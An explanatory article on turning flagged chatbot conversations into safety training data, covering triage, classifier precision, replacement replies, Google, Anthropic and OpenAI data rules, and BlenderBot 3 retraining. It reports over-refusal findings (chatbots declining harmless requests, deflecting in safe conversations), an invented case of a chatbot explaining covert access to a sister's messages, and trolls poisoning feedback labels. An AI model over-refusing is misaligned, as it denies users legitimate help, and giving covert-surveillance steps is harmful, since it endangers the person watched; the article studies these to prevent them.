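# Turning flagged chatbot conversations into safety training data

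## How a flagged conversation becomes a training example

A chatbot with many users will sometimes give a bad reply. It may explain how to do something harmful, mishandle a person in distress, or refuse an innocent request. Developers therefore have software, users or reviewers flag exchanges that may be unsafe or wrong. Some developers also turn the flagged conversations into training data. They check which flags are right, obtain a better reply for the point where the chatbot failed (the replacement reply), and train the next model on the result.

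The published record goes back only a few years. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected harmful text from its own traffic to train a moderation classifier. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) retrained Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 on conversations with its users. Companies publish little about what they do with safety failures today, so outsiders have to infer the sequence. Outside the big AI laboratories, *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the delivery company Meituan retrains a customer-service agent on its own mistakes, such as unfounded claims about an order. The account is a good guide to the mechanics, but we can only infer that AI laboratories treat dangerous replies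 in the same way.

### Why developers want real conversations

Instead of using flagged conversations, a developer could pay people to invent difficult ones, but these differ from production traffic, the conversations real users have with the deployed chatbot. Xu and colleagues point out that hired workers may pick different topics than users do, and that a system trained only on the workers' conversations may not stay safe with the public.

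Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples, and it scored 0.063 at detecting self-harm content in OpenAI's traffic, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled samples from production then raised it to 0.621. A chatbot's replies also affect what users write next, and Jiang and colleagues report that some failures emerge only once a particular model is in service.

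### Setting the flag

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he has fallen out with his adult sister and asks for help with an apology. The chatbot writes a decent one. He then mentions that she is staying with him and asks how to read her messages without her finding out. The chatbot explains how to link her messaging account to his laptop. He thanks it and asks how to stop her phone from showing an alert, and the chatbot answers that too. In this example, the developer's policy forbids helping someone secretly access another person's accounts.

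A classifier, a program that scores text for likely violations, could flag this conversation within moments. According to OpenAI's help page, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company runs such tools on prompts, replies and uploads. Classifiers can check all the traffic, but they catch what their categories cover and what resembles their training data. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful, and that later versions still struggled with deliberate misspellings. A privacy classifier would probably catch the phrase "without her finding out", but it might have caught nothing if the man had asked how to "set up my sister's messages on my laptop".

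Users flag with a thumbs-down button, a report, or a complaint in their next message. They are good at spotting replies that failed *them*, such as wrong answers or needless refusals. The brother got what he wanted, so he has no reason to complain. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a similar pattern in two public collections of chat logs. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection, users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Users also rarely press rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, counted ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

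Reviewers are staff, contractors or outside experts who read whole conversations. They can tell fiction from a plan and notice when a conversation drifts towards harm even though no single message looks alarming. But they are slow and expensive, and they mostly read conversations that a classifier or a user has flagged. They notice something new mainly when they read conversations picked at random.

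### Triage

In the invented case, the classifier flags the man's second request, and the conversation enters a queue for triage. Triage means sorting flags by whether they are correct, what kind of failure they involve and how serious it is. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one such queue, in which trained staff read the flagged activity in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. The document concerns bans and referrals to the police, and does not state whether the same decisions are also used for training.

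Meituan uses its triage results for training. An outside frontier model judges each suspicious conversation, and a separate review step challenges the verdict. Meituan withholds the agent's version and any quality labels and scores from other systems during both steps, because a judge with that information could rely on the labels instead of on what the agent did. Cases the system cannot confirm stay out of the training set. The system then identifies the cause of each failure. If a broken tool or a badly written procedure caused it, engineers repair that component, since retraining the model would only teach it to work around the fault.

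User flags need even more sorting. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports on 495 thumbs-down ratings for an internal assistant at NVIDIA. The team traced 26 to questions sent to the wrong specialist component and an estimated 16 to faulty rewording of the question. The other 453 fitted neither of the two faults the team had set out to fix. Many complaints are also matters of taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions wanting it vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model judge which complaints in real chats should change the answer for everyone who asks the same thing, and the model kept 47.9% of them.

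The sister's messages pass triage easily. A reviewer confirms the violation, finds that no tool caused it, and files the case under privacy with medium severity, because the steps would work but would expose only one person. Reviewers need finely divided categories to make such decisions consistently. OpenAI's 2022 scheme, for instance, distinguished between hateful threats, derogatory stereotypes, and neutral mentions of a group.

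### Why rare harms make triage laborious

A classifier's *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of unsafe messages that it flags. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is unsafe, and a classifier flags 90% of unsafe messages and 0.1% of safe ones. In a million messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags would be correct, a precision of about 8%. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would work for about 36 hours to find 90 usable cases, and they would never see the other ten unsafe messages.

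In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are unsafe, *R* the recall and *F* the share of safe messages wrongly flagged, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half the flags in the example to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 safe messages. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it usually lowers recall too.

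Rates this low do occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 0.05%, the classifier in the example would have 31% precision, which still means about two false alarms for every true one. OpenAI accepts false alarms to get useful recall.

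Test results can hide how often a detector's flags would be wrong in real traffic, because test sets often contain as many harmful messages as harmless ones. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found no false flags from the service's gambling-harm detector on a balanced set of 236 messages. But the set was so small that, within the margin of error, as few as 20% of the detector's flags could be correct in traffic where 1% of messages are harmful.

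Developers can make better use of reviewers' time by choosing which text they read. Markov and colleagues combined random samples with text that their classifier scored as probably harmful and text on which it was most uncertain. About 40% of this selection deserved some harmful label, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. Hateful threats still made up only 0.67% of the selection. The labels also needed checking, but random audits were nearly useless because almost everything was safe and almost every label was therefore correct. The auditors instead drew separate samples of suspected violations for each category.

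### Writing and checking the replacement reply

The chatbot failed twice in the invented conversation, first over the messages and then over the alert. Jiang and colleagues would cut the conversation at the first failure. They would keep everything before that point word for word as the input and discard the rest, because a chatbot that had declined the first request would never have received the second in the same form.

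Next, a person or a *rewriter*, a model that produces replacement replies, writes what the chatbot should have said. The new reply may be a refusal or a *safe completion*, which helps as far as the safety rules allow. In a safe completion here, the chatbot could tell him that reading her messages in secret would invade her privacy, and offer to help him ask her about whatever is worrying him.

The writer has seen the rest of the conversation, which the chatbot could not have seen when it replied. Meituan's rules forbid using this knowledge in a replacement reply, so a good reply to the brother would not mention the phone alert, which he had yet to bring up. An automatic check then confirms that nothing else in the example has changed. A separate verifier tests whether the new reply fixes the fault and follows the policy in force at the time, and rejects any reply that fails on even one point.

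The wording of safety replies in the training data can affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only the structure of the safety replies. When the replies opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, a version of Llama 3.1 answered only 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in one standard test. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Declining or deflecting a safe request is called *over-refusal*. When Kim and Kim cut the apology and kept the reasons, the model answered 71% of the questions. Its compliance with truly harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another.

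### The forms of the finished data

The corrected case can enter training in several forms.

| Form | What the developer stores | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The conversation up to his request, with the replacement reply | Makes the model more likely to produce that reply |
| Preference pair | The same conversation with both replies, the new one marked better | Teaches the model, or a separate scoring model, to rank the new reply higher |
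| Prompt with a grading rubric | The conversation and a checklist: no steps for secret access, no accusations, an offer of other help | Has the model write its own replies, scores them against the checklist and reinforces the high scorers |
| Negative example | The conversation with the original bad reply | Makes the model less likely to produce that reply |

Training on demonstrations is called *supervised fine-tuning*. It adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each successive word in the example. The example provides one good answer but no information about why the old one was bad.

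A preference pair contrasts a better reply with a worse one. Developers can train the chatbot on pairs directly or use them to build a *reward model*, whose scores for replies guide the chatbot's later training. In the usual method, if the reward model scores the better reply *a* and the worse one *b*, it predicts that a rater prefers the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), and training raises that probability. Xu and colleagues trained a simpler reward model to classify single replies as good or bad.

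Rubrics are used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A rubric doesn't dictate the wording of a reply, and it can be used without a replacement reply. However, the grader is usually another model, and training can drift towards replies that score well without being better. A negative example doesn't need a replacement reply either, but it doesn't show what the chatbot should say instead.

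The form of the training example can determine whether training works. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on the same small batch of repaired cases in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning broke down during training. Preference training produced an agent that passed customers straight to a human and completed only 15.1% of simulated cases. The third method, which Meituan adopted, kept the completion rate at 94.1%. A frozen copy of the model receives the diagnosis and the repair, and the model in training, which receives neither, learns to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities. One company ran this comparison on one model, and larger or more varied batches might give different results.

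### Mixing, training and testing

A model trained only on corrected failures would learn to treat every request as suspect, so developers mix safety examples with ordinary ones. Kim and Kim used one safety example for every four ordinary ones. For the case of the sister's messages, it would be useful to include similar but harmless requests, such as one from a man locked out of his own phone, or one from a man helping his grandmother, at her request, to read her messages on a bigger screen. Meituan also limits repetition so that a few common failures don't dominate the training. It typically keeps no more than two examples of the same situation in which customers repeatedly ask for a human.

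The new model then has to pass tests for unsafe replies and for over-refusal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers improve it in repeated rounds and target both problems. They release a new version only after automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad replies. A fair test of the invented case would use new, differently worded requests for secret access, because a model can learn to handle one conversation about a sister's phone and still help a jealous husband gain such access.

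Meituan keeps its training and test cases apart, compares each candidate with the outside model it is meant to replace, and requires a person to approve the release. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. But the same inspection procedure found the failures used for training and counted those in the test, so any kind of failure it doesn't detect would be missing from both.

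### Who writes the reply, and what nobody flags

Who should write the replacement reply is still an open question. People with the right expertise can supply judgement that a model lacks, but they are expensive and don't always agree with one another. A model can rewrite thousands of replies in a consistent style, but it may pass its own blind spots on to every model trained on them. Rubrics don't settle the question, because someone still has to write the rubric and a person or model has to apply it.

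A model also misses things when its safety data comes only from failures that existing flags catch. The ten unsafe messages that the classifier missed in the worked example will tend to be oddly worded or of a kind that nobody had thought to define. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the truth is known only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. Jiang and colleagues guard against it by also inspecting some conversations with low suspicion scores, since taking only the top-scored cases would entrench the bias of the screening.

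Reading randomly chosen conversations is a more direct way to find cases the software missed, but it works poorly when the harm is rare. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations out of 20,000 from a mental-health chatbot, without knowing which ones the software had flagged. Even if a sample of that size contained no missed cases, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3 in 600, or 0.5%, which is fifty times a rate of one in 10,000.

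## What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about reusing reviewed chats

Reviewers can correct only the chats that a company keeps and lets them read, and the company's terms limit which of those it may train on. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules in terms of service, privacy notices and help pages. Companies write these documents partly to reserve rights, so the documents describe what a company may do with a flagged chat and only occasionally what it does. They are still the main public evidence of what happens to consumer chats.

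### Training a classifier or training the chatbot

In the earlier invented example of a man who asked how to read his sister's messages, the developer could add the conversation to a classifier's training data once a reviewer has confirmed the violation. This requires only a label, and it would make the classifier more likely to flag or block a similar request. It would not change the chatbot, which would explain the steps again if the classifier missed the next such request. To train the chatbot itself to decline, the developer needs a replacement reply or a rubric.

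Privacy documents tend to describe both training classifiers and training the chatbot itself as improving safety. The two can overlap, since a classifier trained on flagged chats could score the chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning and so change them indirectly. None of the three companies mentions this possibility in its privacy documents.

### Google's reviewers suggest better replies

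Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) comes closest to describing replacement replies. Reviewers, some of them from outside contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better replies, which Google uses to help improve its models' future responses. The notice is dated 29 June 2026, and the accompanying FAQ is dated 10 August.

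Google uses people's corrections to change how the chatbot replies, but it doesn't state whether they become demonstrations, the preferred replies in preference pairs, or something else. It also doesn't explain how it picks the subset of chats for review, so outsiders can't tell how many of them had been flagged. Google separates chats from the user's account before contractors see them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

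Users can opt out by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. Google then stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its AI models on them, but people may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public. It is unclear whether Google could train a safety classifier on a harmful chat read for that purpose. In a passage on European law, Google gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protecting people from harm, and lists the use of chats to improve Gemini's responses separately. This suggests that Google may use an opted-out chat to update a classifier, but not to improve Gemini's responses. However, a classifier is arguably an AI model, and Google promises not to train its AI models on these chats.

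Sending feedback overrides the setting. Google then collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files, and may use all of it to improve its models. Google lists detecting and avoiding unsafe requests and responses as one purpose.

### Anthropic's exception for flagged chats

Anthropic's rules have changed more. Under earlier consumer terms, Anthropic promised not to train on users' chats unless they gave feedback or a chat was flagged for trust and safety review. It could use the reviewed chats to detect violations and enforce its rules, including by training models for its trust and safety team. A passage in a superseded version of its *Privacy Policy* went further and mentioned training "internal generative models", as well as classifiers, on flagged content. Generative models write text, so this could have meant a version of the chatbot Claude,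 but it could equally have meant a tool that the public never used.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, asked consumers to choose whether the company could train on their chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic told users that their chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations, which would mean a better classifier. It also said the chats would improve Claude's skills, such as coding, analysis and reasoning, but did not mention safer replies.

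Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, are broader than the announcement. Under these terms, the company will use flagged chats for "model training" even if the user has opted out. The permitted purposes are to detect harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance our safety research". Teaching Claude to decline the brother's request could plausibly count as safety research. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, as it stood in August 2026, describes a narrower use, in which flagged chats help the company detect and act on violations, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". Neither document mentions anyone writing replacement replies for flagged chats.

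Anthropic's latest privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, seems to keep the exception. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, opting out still doesn't cover flagged chats or feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarizes the revision, tells users that they can control whether their conversations improve its models but doesn't mention the exception.

If the user has left training on, Anthropic may train Claude on a flagged chat as it may on any other. According to a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that its software flags as violations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps chats that users let it train on for up to five years, and feedback for five years. Anthropic may therefore still have a flagged chat's score after deleting the text needed to check whether the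 classifier was right.

### OpenAI's opt-out does not stop abuse reviews

On an undated help page about consumer data, OpenAI lists four reasons why staff or contractors may open a user's chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve the models. Opting out removes only the last reason, so a reviewer could still read the brother's conversation whatever his settings. But in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, OpenAI promises not to train its models on new conversations once a user has opted out. Unlike Anthropic, it mentions no exception for flagged chats, and it doesn't specify whether "our models" includes safety classifiers.

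If the brother hasn't opted out, OpenAI may train ChatGPT on the conversation. The company used production traffic in GPT-4's safety training, but it hasn't specified whether it does the same with flagged chats today. In its April 2026 account of the review queue, it says only that it strengthens its models and detection methods in response to observed usage. That could mean that reviewers' verdicts go straight into ChatGPT's training data, or that staff notice a pattern and write new examples of it. OpenAI also sends some content to contractors for annotation and safety work, but doesn't state whether they suggest replies as Google's reviewers do.

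If a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, from December 2025, describes a similar rule for Claude. If the brother had opted out and then pressed thumbs-up, he would have made the conversation available for training and marked the harmful reply as good. Unless triage caught the mistake, training could reinforce the reply.

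### The three companies compared

The table covers consumer accounts. "Not stated" refers to the documents discussed above.

| | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the main documents | June and August 2026 | Terms from October 2025, help pages from July and August 2026 | April and August 2026, and one undated page |
| Who may read a flagged or selected chat | Trained reviewers, including contractors | Not stated | Authorised staff and contractors |
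| How long the company keeps it | Up to 3 years after review | Up to 2 years, with scores for up to 7 | Not stated for flagged chats |
| May it train the chatbot if the user allows training? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May it train the chatbot after an opt-out? | Only if the user sends feedback | The terms allow "model training" for safety purposes, but the help page mentions only Safeguards models | Only if the user gives feedback |
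| May it train a safety classifier after an opt-out? | Suggested but not stated outright | Yes | Not stated |
| Does anyone write a better reply? | Reviewers suggest one | Not stated | Not stated |

### Business accounts and zero retention

Different rules apply to business customers. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. According to OpenAI's developer documentation from autumn 2026, the API rule dates from 1 March 2023. OpenAI's 2022 moderation study, which used production samples, predates that rule. An organisation can still opt in, and OpenAI invites API customers to share feedback or traffic for future testing and training.

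Google and Anthropic also treat business accounts separately. Google promised customers of its office software that people wouldn't review their Gemini chats and that it wouldn't train generative models on them, according to an April 2025 copy of a page for those customers. Anthropic's 2025 changes to its training rules don't apply to commercial plans. But as of June 2026, Anthropic kept flagged business chats for up to two years, the same as flagged consumer chats.

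Some customers go further and ask the developer to store nothing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. It also previews Private Safety Processing, a system that searches related requests for patterns of misuse. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. Its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it, for instance in an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material.

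OpenAI could use these alerts to count failures of a given type and then pay testers to invent similar ones. But nobody at the company could write a replacement reply for the original conversation.

In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if reasonably needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. People may then read the content that classifiers flag. The same documentation still lists API traffic as not used for training.

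Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, plans to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models because it considers this essential for catching attacks spread over several requests. Longer storage would give its detection systems more data to analyze, but it wouldn't by itself give the company permission to train on the chats.

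### Conversations that never reach the training data

These rules restrict which conversations can be used before any classifier flags them. Suppose two kinds of failure each occur in 100 conversations a month. The first kind, such as continuing to edit files after the user has said to stop, is typical of office work, and 90 of the cases occur in business accounts. The second kind, such as giving bad advice to someone in distress, is typical of private life, and only 10 of the cases occur in business accounts. If the developer can't train on business chats and a fifth of consumer conversations come from people who have opted out, 8 cases of the first kind and 72 of the second remain.

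A classifier that catches 90% of both kinds would then supply about 7 office cases and 65 private ones. The training data would contain about nine times as many private cases as office cases, although both failures were equally common. Better flagging couldn't correct this, since even a perfect classifier would supply 8 office cases and 72 private ones.

The real imbalance is unknown, partly because none of the three companies gives the share of users who opt out in the documents above. Users who opt out may also have different conversations from other users. Google and OpenAI advise people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A user who follows this advice might leave out the details of an illness or a crime, or switch to a temporary chat, which neither company uses for training. Sensitive conversations may therefore be rarer in the training data than in all users'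 chats. The effect could be small, though, because someone in a crisis may not think about privacy settings.

Anthropic's exception for flagged chats recovers only some of the lost cases. If a user has opted out and never gives feedback, her conversations can enter training only if they are flagged. Failures that the classifier misses stay out, as do the harmless chats that would show her normal use. This adds to the problem of selective labels, because for these users flagging determines both which failures the developer learns about and which conversations it may train on.

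A developer that knew the true proportions could give the rarer cases more weight. In the example, it could count each office case nine times, but that would only repeat the same seven conversations. If a failure occurred only in business accounts, the developer would have no real conversation to repeat unless a customer agreed to share one.

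## BlenderBot 3: a public chatbot retrained on its own unsafe replies

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules about flagged chats but few details of how they train on them. Meta has published far more about BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it opened to the public in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot and its launch. Xu and colleagues report how Meta retrained it in 2023 as BlenderBot 3x, including the methods that failed. Meta also released the conversations.

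The models are old and weak by current standards, and Meta compared most of its methods on a small version with 3 billion parameters. The exact scores are mainly of historical interest, but developers still face some of the same problems.

### Collecting the conversations

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States who accepted that Meta might release their conversations for research. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the release. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a user who pressed thumbs-down chose a reason from a short menu, such as off topic, nonsensical or rude. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The 2023 retraining used the ratings and reasons but not the users' written answers. In a separate project, JUICER, Meta researchers studied how to use such comments.

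A safety layer checked each reply before the user saw it. If a classifier or keyword list flagged the reply, the chatbot changed the subject instead. It did the same when the layer flagged the user's message, and it had fixed responses for topics such as self-harm and covid. Any unsafe reply that reached a user was therefore one this layer had missed.

The deployment produced over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on 227,637 of the conversations, held between 5 August and 17 November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial and 167,509 were standard. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a cut-off of 1% would have made 47% of the conversations adversarial.

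Paid crowdworkers then judged a sample of messages. They found 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. The rates for users' messages were much higher, at 4.8% and 23.0%. Publicity may have contributed to users' behavior. In a small advertising trial before the launch, users were far less hostile. After the launch, many wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. The failures a developer collects therefore depend partly on who uses the chatbot and why.

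### Filtering out unreliable users

A user can spoil the training data by praising an insult or by reporting a harmless reply as rude. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test called SafetyMix to measure how well software can filter out such users. They divided messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe among simulated users, about ten each. Half the data came from honest users and half from "trolls", who in the main experiment gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A safety classifier misclassified 4% of new messages when trained only on honest users' labels, and 31% when the trolls' labels were included.

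The filters search for user labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. The researchers divide the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and compare its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They repeat this until they have checked every label. They can then drop individual messages whose labels differ from the predictions, drop every message from users whose labels differ too often, or do both. For example, if they do both and drop users whose labels differ more than 50% of the time, they remove all ten messages from a user with six mismatched labels, but only the two mismatched messages from a user with two.

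Dropping only individual messages cut the error rate from 31% to 19%, and dropping only whole users cut it to 23%. Doing both cut it to 12%, close to the 8% a perfect filter would have achieved. Most trolls mislabel many messages, so a user's record helps identify them, but they also label some messages correctly, and those are worth keeping.

All of these filters made results worse against one type of troll, who sends only subtly unsafe messages and marks them all as safe. The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% without a filter to 28%, and removing whole users raised it to 38%. The message-by-message check caught only 12% of these trolls' messages, and most of what it removed came from honest users. A likely reason is that the checking classifiers had learned from the same false labels.

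BlenderBot's users didn't label their own messages, so Ju and colleagues treated every message as if its sender had marked it safe. In a check on 527 deployment messages, the methods that considered a user's whole record still detected trolls better.

For the 2023 retraining, Xu and colleagues filtered the data by removing all of some users' ratings. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead gave 88.8%, although users had supplied about four times as many ratings. The comparison favours the crowdworkers because the test also used crowdworkers' verdicts, and only those on which all three agreed. Even so, paying people to label a modest sample seems to have helped much more than filtering the free ratings.

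Honest users can also reward unsafe replies, as Liu, Zhang and Choi found in 2025.

### Extending the ratings with a reward model

Users rated fewer than one reply in twenty, so the researchers used the reward model to label the rest as good or bad. They chose a version trained on the crowdworkers' labels, the users' ratings and several public safety datasets. The safety datasets were important because unsafe replies were rare in the deployment data. Adding these datasets raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate safety test from 87.6% to 98.2%, but lowered its accuracy on general quality from 89.2% to 87.5%.

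The chatbot could learn from the good replies through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For the bad replies, the team used a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a score, and higher-scoring words are more likely to appear. The Cringe loss goes through a bad reply word by word. For each word, it takes the model's highest-scoring alternatives and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. If the bad reply's word scores *b* and the alternative scores *a*, the loss is

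log(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If the word in the bad reply scores 4 and the alternative scores 2, the loss is about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to about 0.13. Preference training applies the same formula to whole replies, but the Cringe loss takes its alternatives from the model itself, so nobody has to supply a better reply.

Adolphs and colleagues tested the Cringe loss on an early BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, using toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts. The original model's replies were safe 59.4% of the time. An older method, which only lowers the probability of unwanted words, raised this to 86.7%, and one round of the Cringe loss raised it to 94.5%. The researchers then had the new model write more replies, labeled them with a classifier, and trained on those too, which raised the figure to 99.9%. The same classifier produced the labels and the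 final score, so the last figure is probably inflated, but the method also did well when measured with a different safety tool.

The method assumes that the model already has reasonable alternatives among its top choices and that the labels are honest. Adolphs and colleagues warn that some users of a real chatbot will give false feedback on purpose.

### What the ratings improved

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the deployment data on the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They measured quality as the share of new replies that the reward model rated good. The original chatbot scored 83.3%. Training it to imitate all its past replies, good and bad, gave 84.2%, and training it to imitate the users' messages gave 79.0%. Using only the replies that users had rated gave 85.1%.

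Once the reward model had labelled all the replies, the score rose to 90.4%. Training on new replies from the improved model, again labelled by the reward model, raised it to 94.5%. These gains may be overstated, because the reward model was scoring replies from a model trained on its labels. But the new replies also shared more words with replies written by experts.

Training only on the replies labelled good gave 90.3%, almost the same as training on both good and bad replies. But adding the bad replies brought the wording closer to that of the experts.

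None of this made the small chatbot safer in the most hostile conversations. After one round of training on good and bad replies, 59.8% of its replies there were safe, down from 64.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model scored replies on many things besides safety and may have labelled some unsafe replies as good.

### Building deflections into the model

The team therefore tried replacing unsafe replies with safe ones, a method that several of them had used in Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, and called "baked-in" safety. A classifier checks the training conversations, and when it flags either the last message or the reply to it, a program replaces the reply with a fixed polite sentence or a change of subject, such as asking whether the user would like to talk about paddleboarding. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches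 the chatbot to give such replies itself.

Deleting the offensive conversations would leave the chatbot with no practice in handling hostile messages, and it might copy their language. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can switch off a separate filter, which was a practical concern for Meta because it releases many of its models.

The 2020 experiments had already shown that a chatbot could learn to deflect too often. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model from scratch on forum discussions, after replacing many of the offensive exchanges with changes of subject. The safety classifier flagged 0.05% of its replies to forum posts, compared with 15.9% for a model trained without safety measures. But the new model changed the subject so often in harmless conversations that its replies overlapped with human replies about half as much as the other model's did.

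Further training on ordinary conversations alone restored the overlap, but the share of flagged replies rose again to 13.2%. The researchers then added changes of subject to this training too. When these made up a large enough share of the examples, the classifier flagged 0.2% of replies, and the conversational score stayed about the same. The balance between safety examples and ordinary ones therefore also mattered in the last stage of training.

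Filtering replies with a classifier was still safer than baked-in training. In hostile conversations, people judged 55.0% of an ordinary 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot's replies acceptable. Baked-in training raised this to 75.6%, while running the same classifier on the chatbot's replies as it talked raised it to 87.2%. Shuster and colleagues cite this earlier work as the reason BlenderBot 3 used a separate classifier instead of baked-in replies.

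### Five attempts at safer replies

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tried baked-in training again, this time with failures from the deployment. They picked out unsafe replies with a retrained safety classifier and tested five ways of using them. Each added new examples to the training on good and bad replies described above.

The first variant kept the unsafe replies and used the Cringe loss to make them less likely. The second replaced every unsafe reply with one fixed message, in which the chatbot called the subject sensitive and asked to talk about something else. The third varied the message. A program picked a topic from the user's last message and inserted it into one of several templates, so that the chatbot would name the topic it was avoiding. The fourth also paired these varied messages with harmless conversations as negative examples, so that the Cringe loss would make the chatbot less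 likely to deflect in harmless conversations. The fifth combined the first and fourth.

In the table, quality again means the share of replies that the reward model rated good, and the safety classifier determined which replies were safe. The classifier used during the deployment had flagged no messages in the ordinary conversations and at least 5% of messages in the most hostile ones, where the reward model had also rated BlenderBot's original reply bad.

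| Training of the small BlenderBot 3 | Quality | Safe replies in ordinary conversations | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Retrained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Variant 1: also penalise unsafe replies | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Variant 2: one fixed safe message | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Variant 3: varied safe messages | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
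| Variant 4: varied messages, with deflection penalised in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Variant 5: variants 1 and 4 together | 88.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

Penalising the unsafe replies barely improved safety and often made the chatbot incoherent. Xu and colleagues think the chatbot lacked good examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. The Cringe loss makes a bad word less likely than another of the model's top predictions, but that other word may be no better. This is a serious limitation for developers who hope to use negative examples without writing replacement replies.

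With one fixed message, almost every reply was safe, but quality fell from 90.4% to 39.7% because the chatbot had learned to give the message in harmless conversations too. The researchers suggest that the message appeared too often in the training data and that the model had trouble learning which conversations it belonged in. The safety scores couldn't reveal the problem, because a chatbot that always gave this message would be safe 100% of the time.

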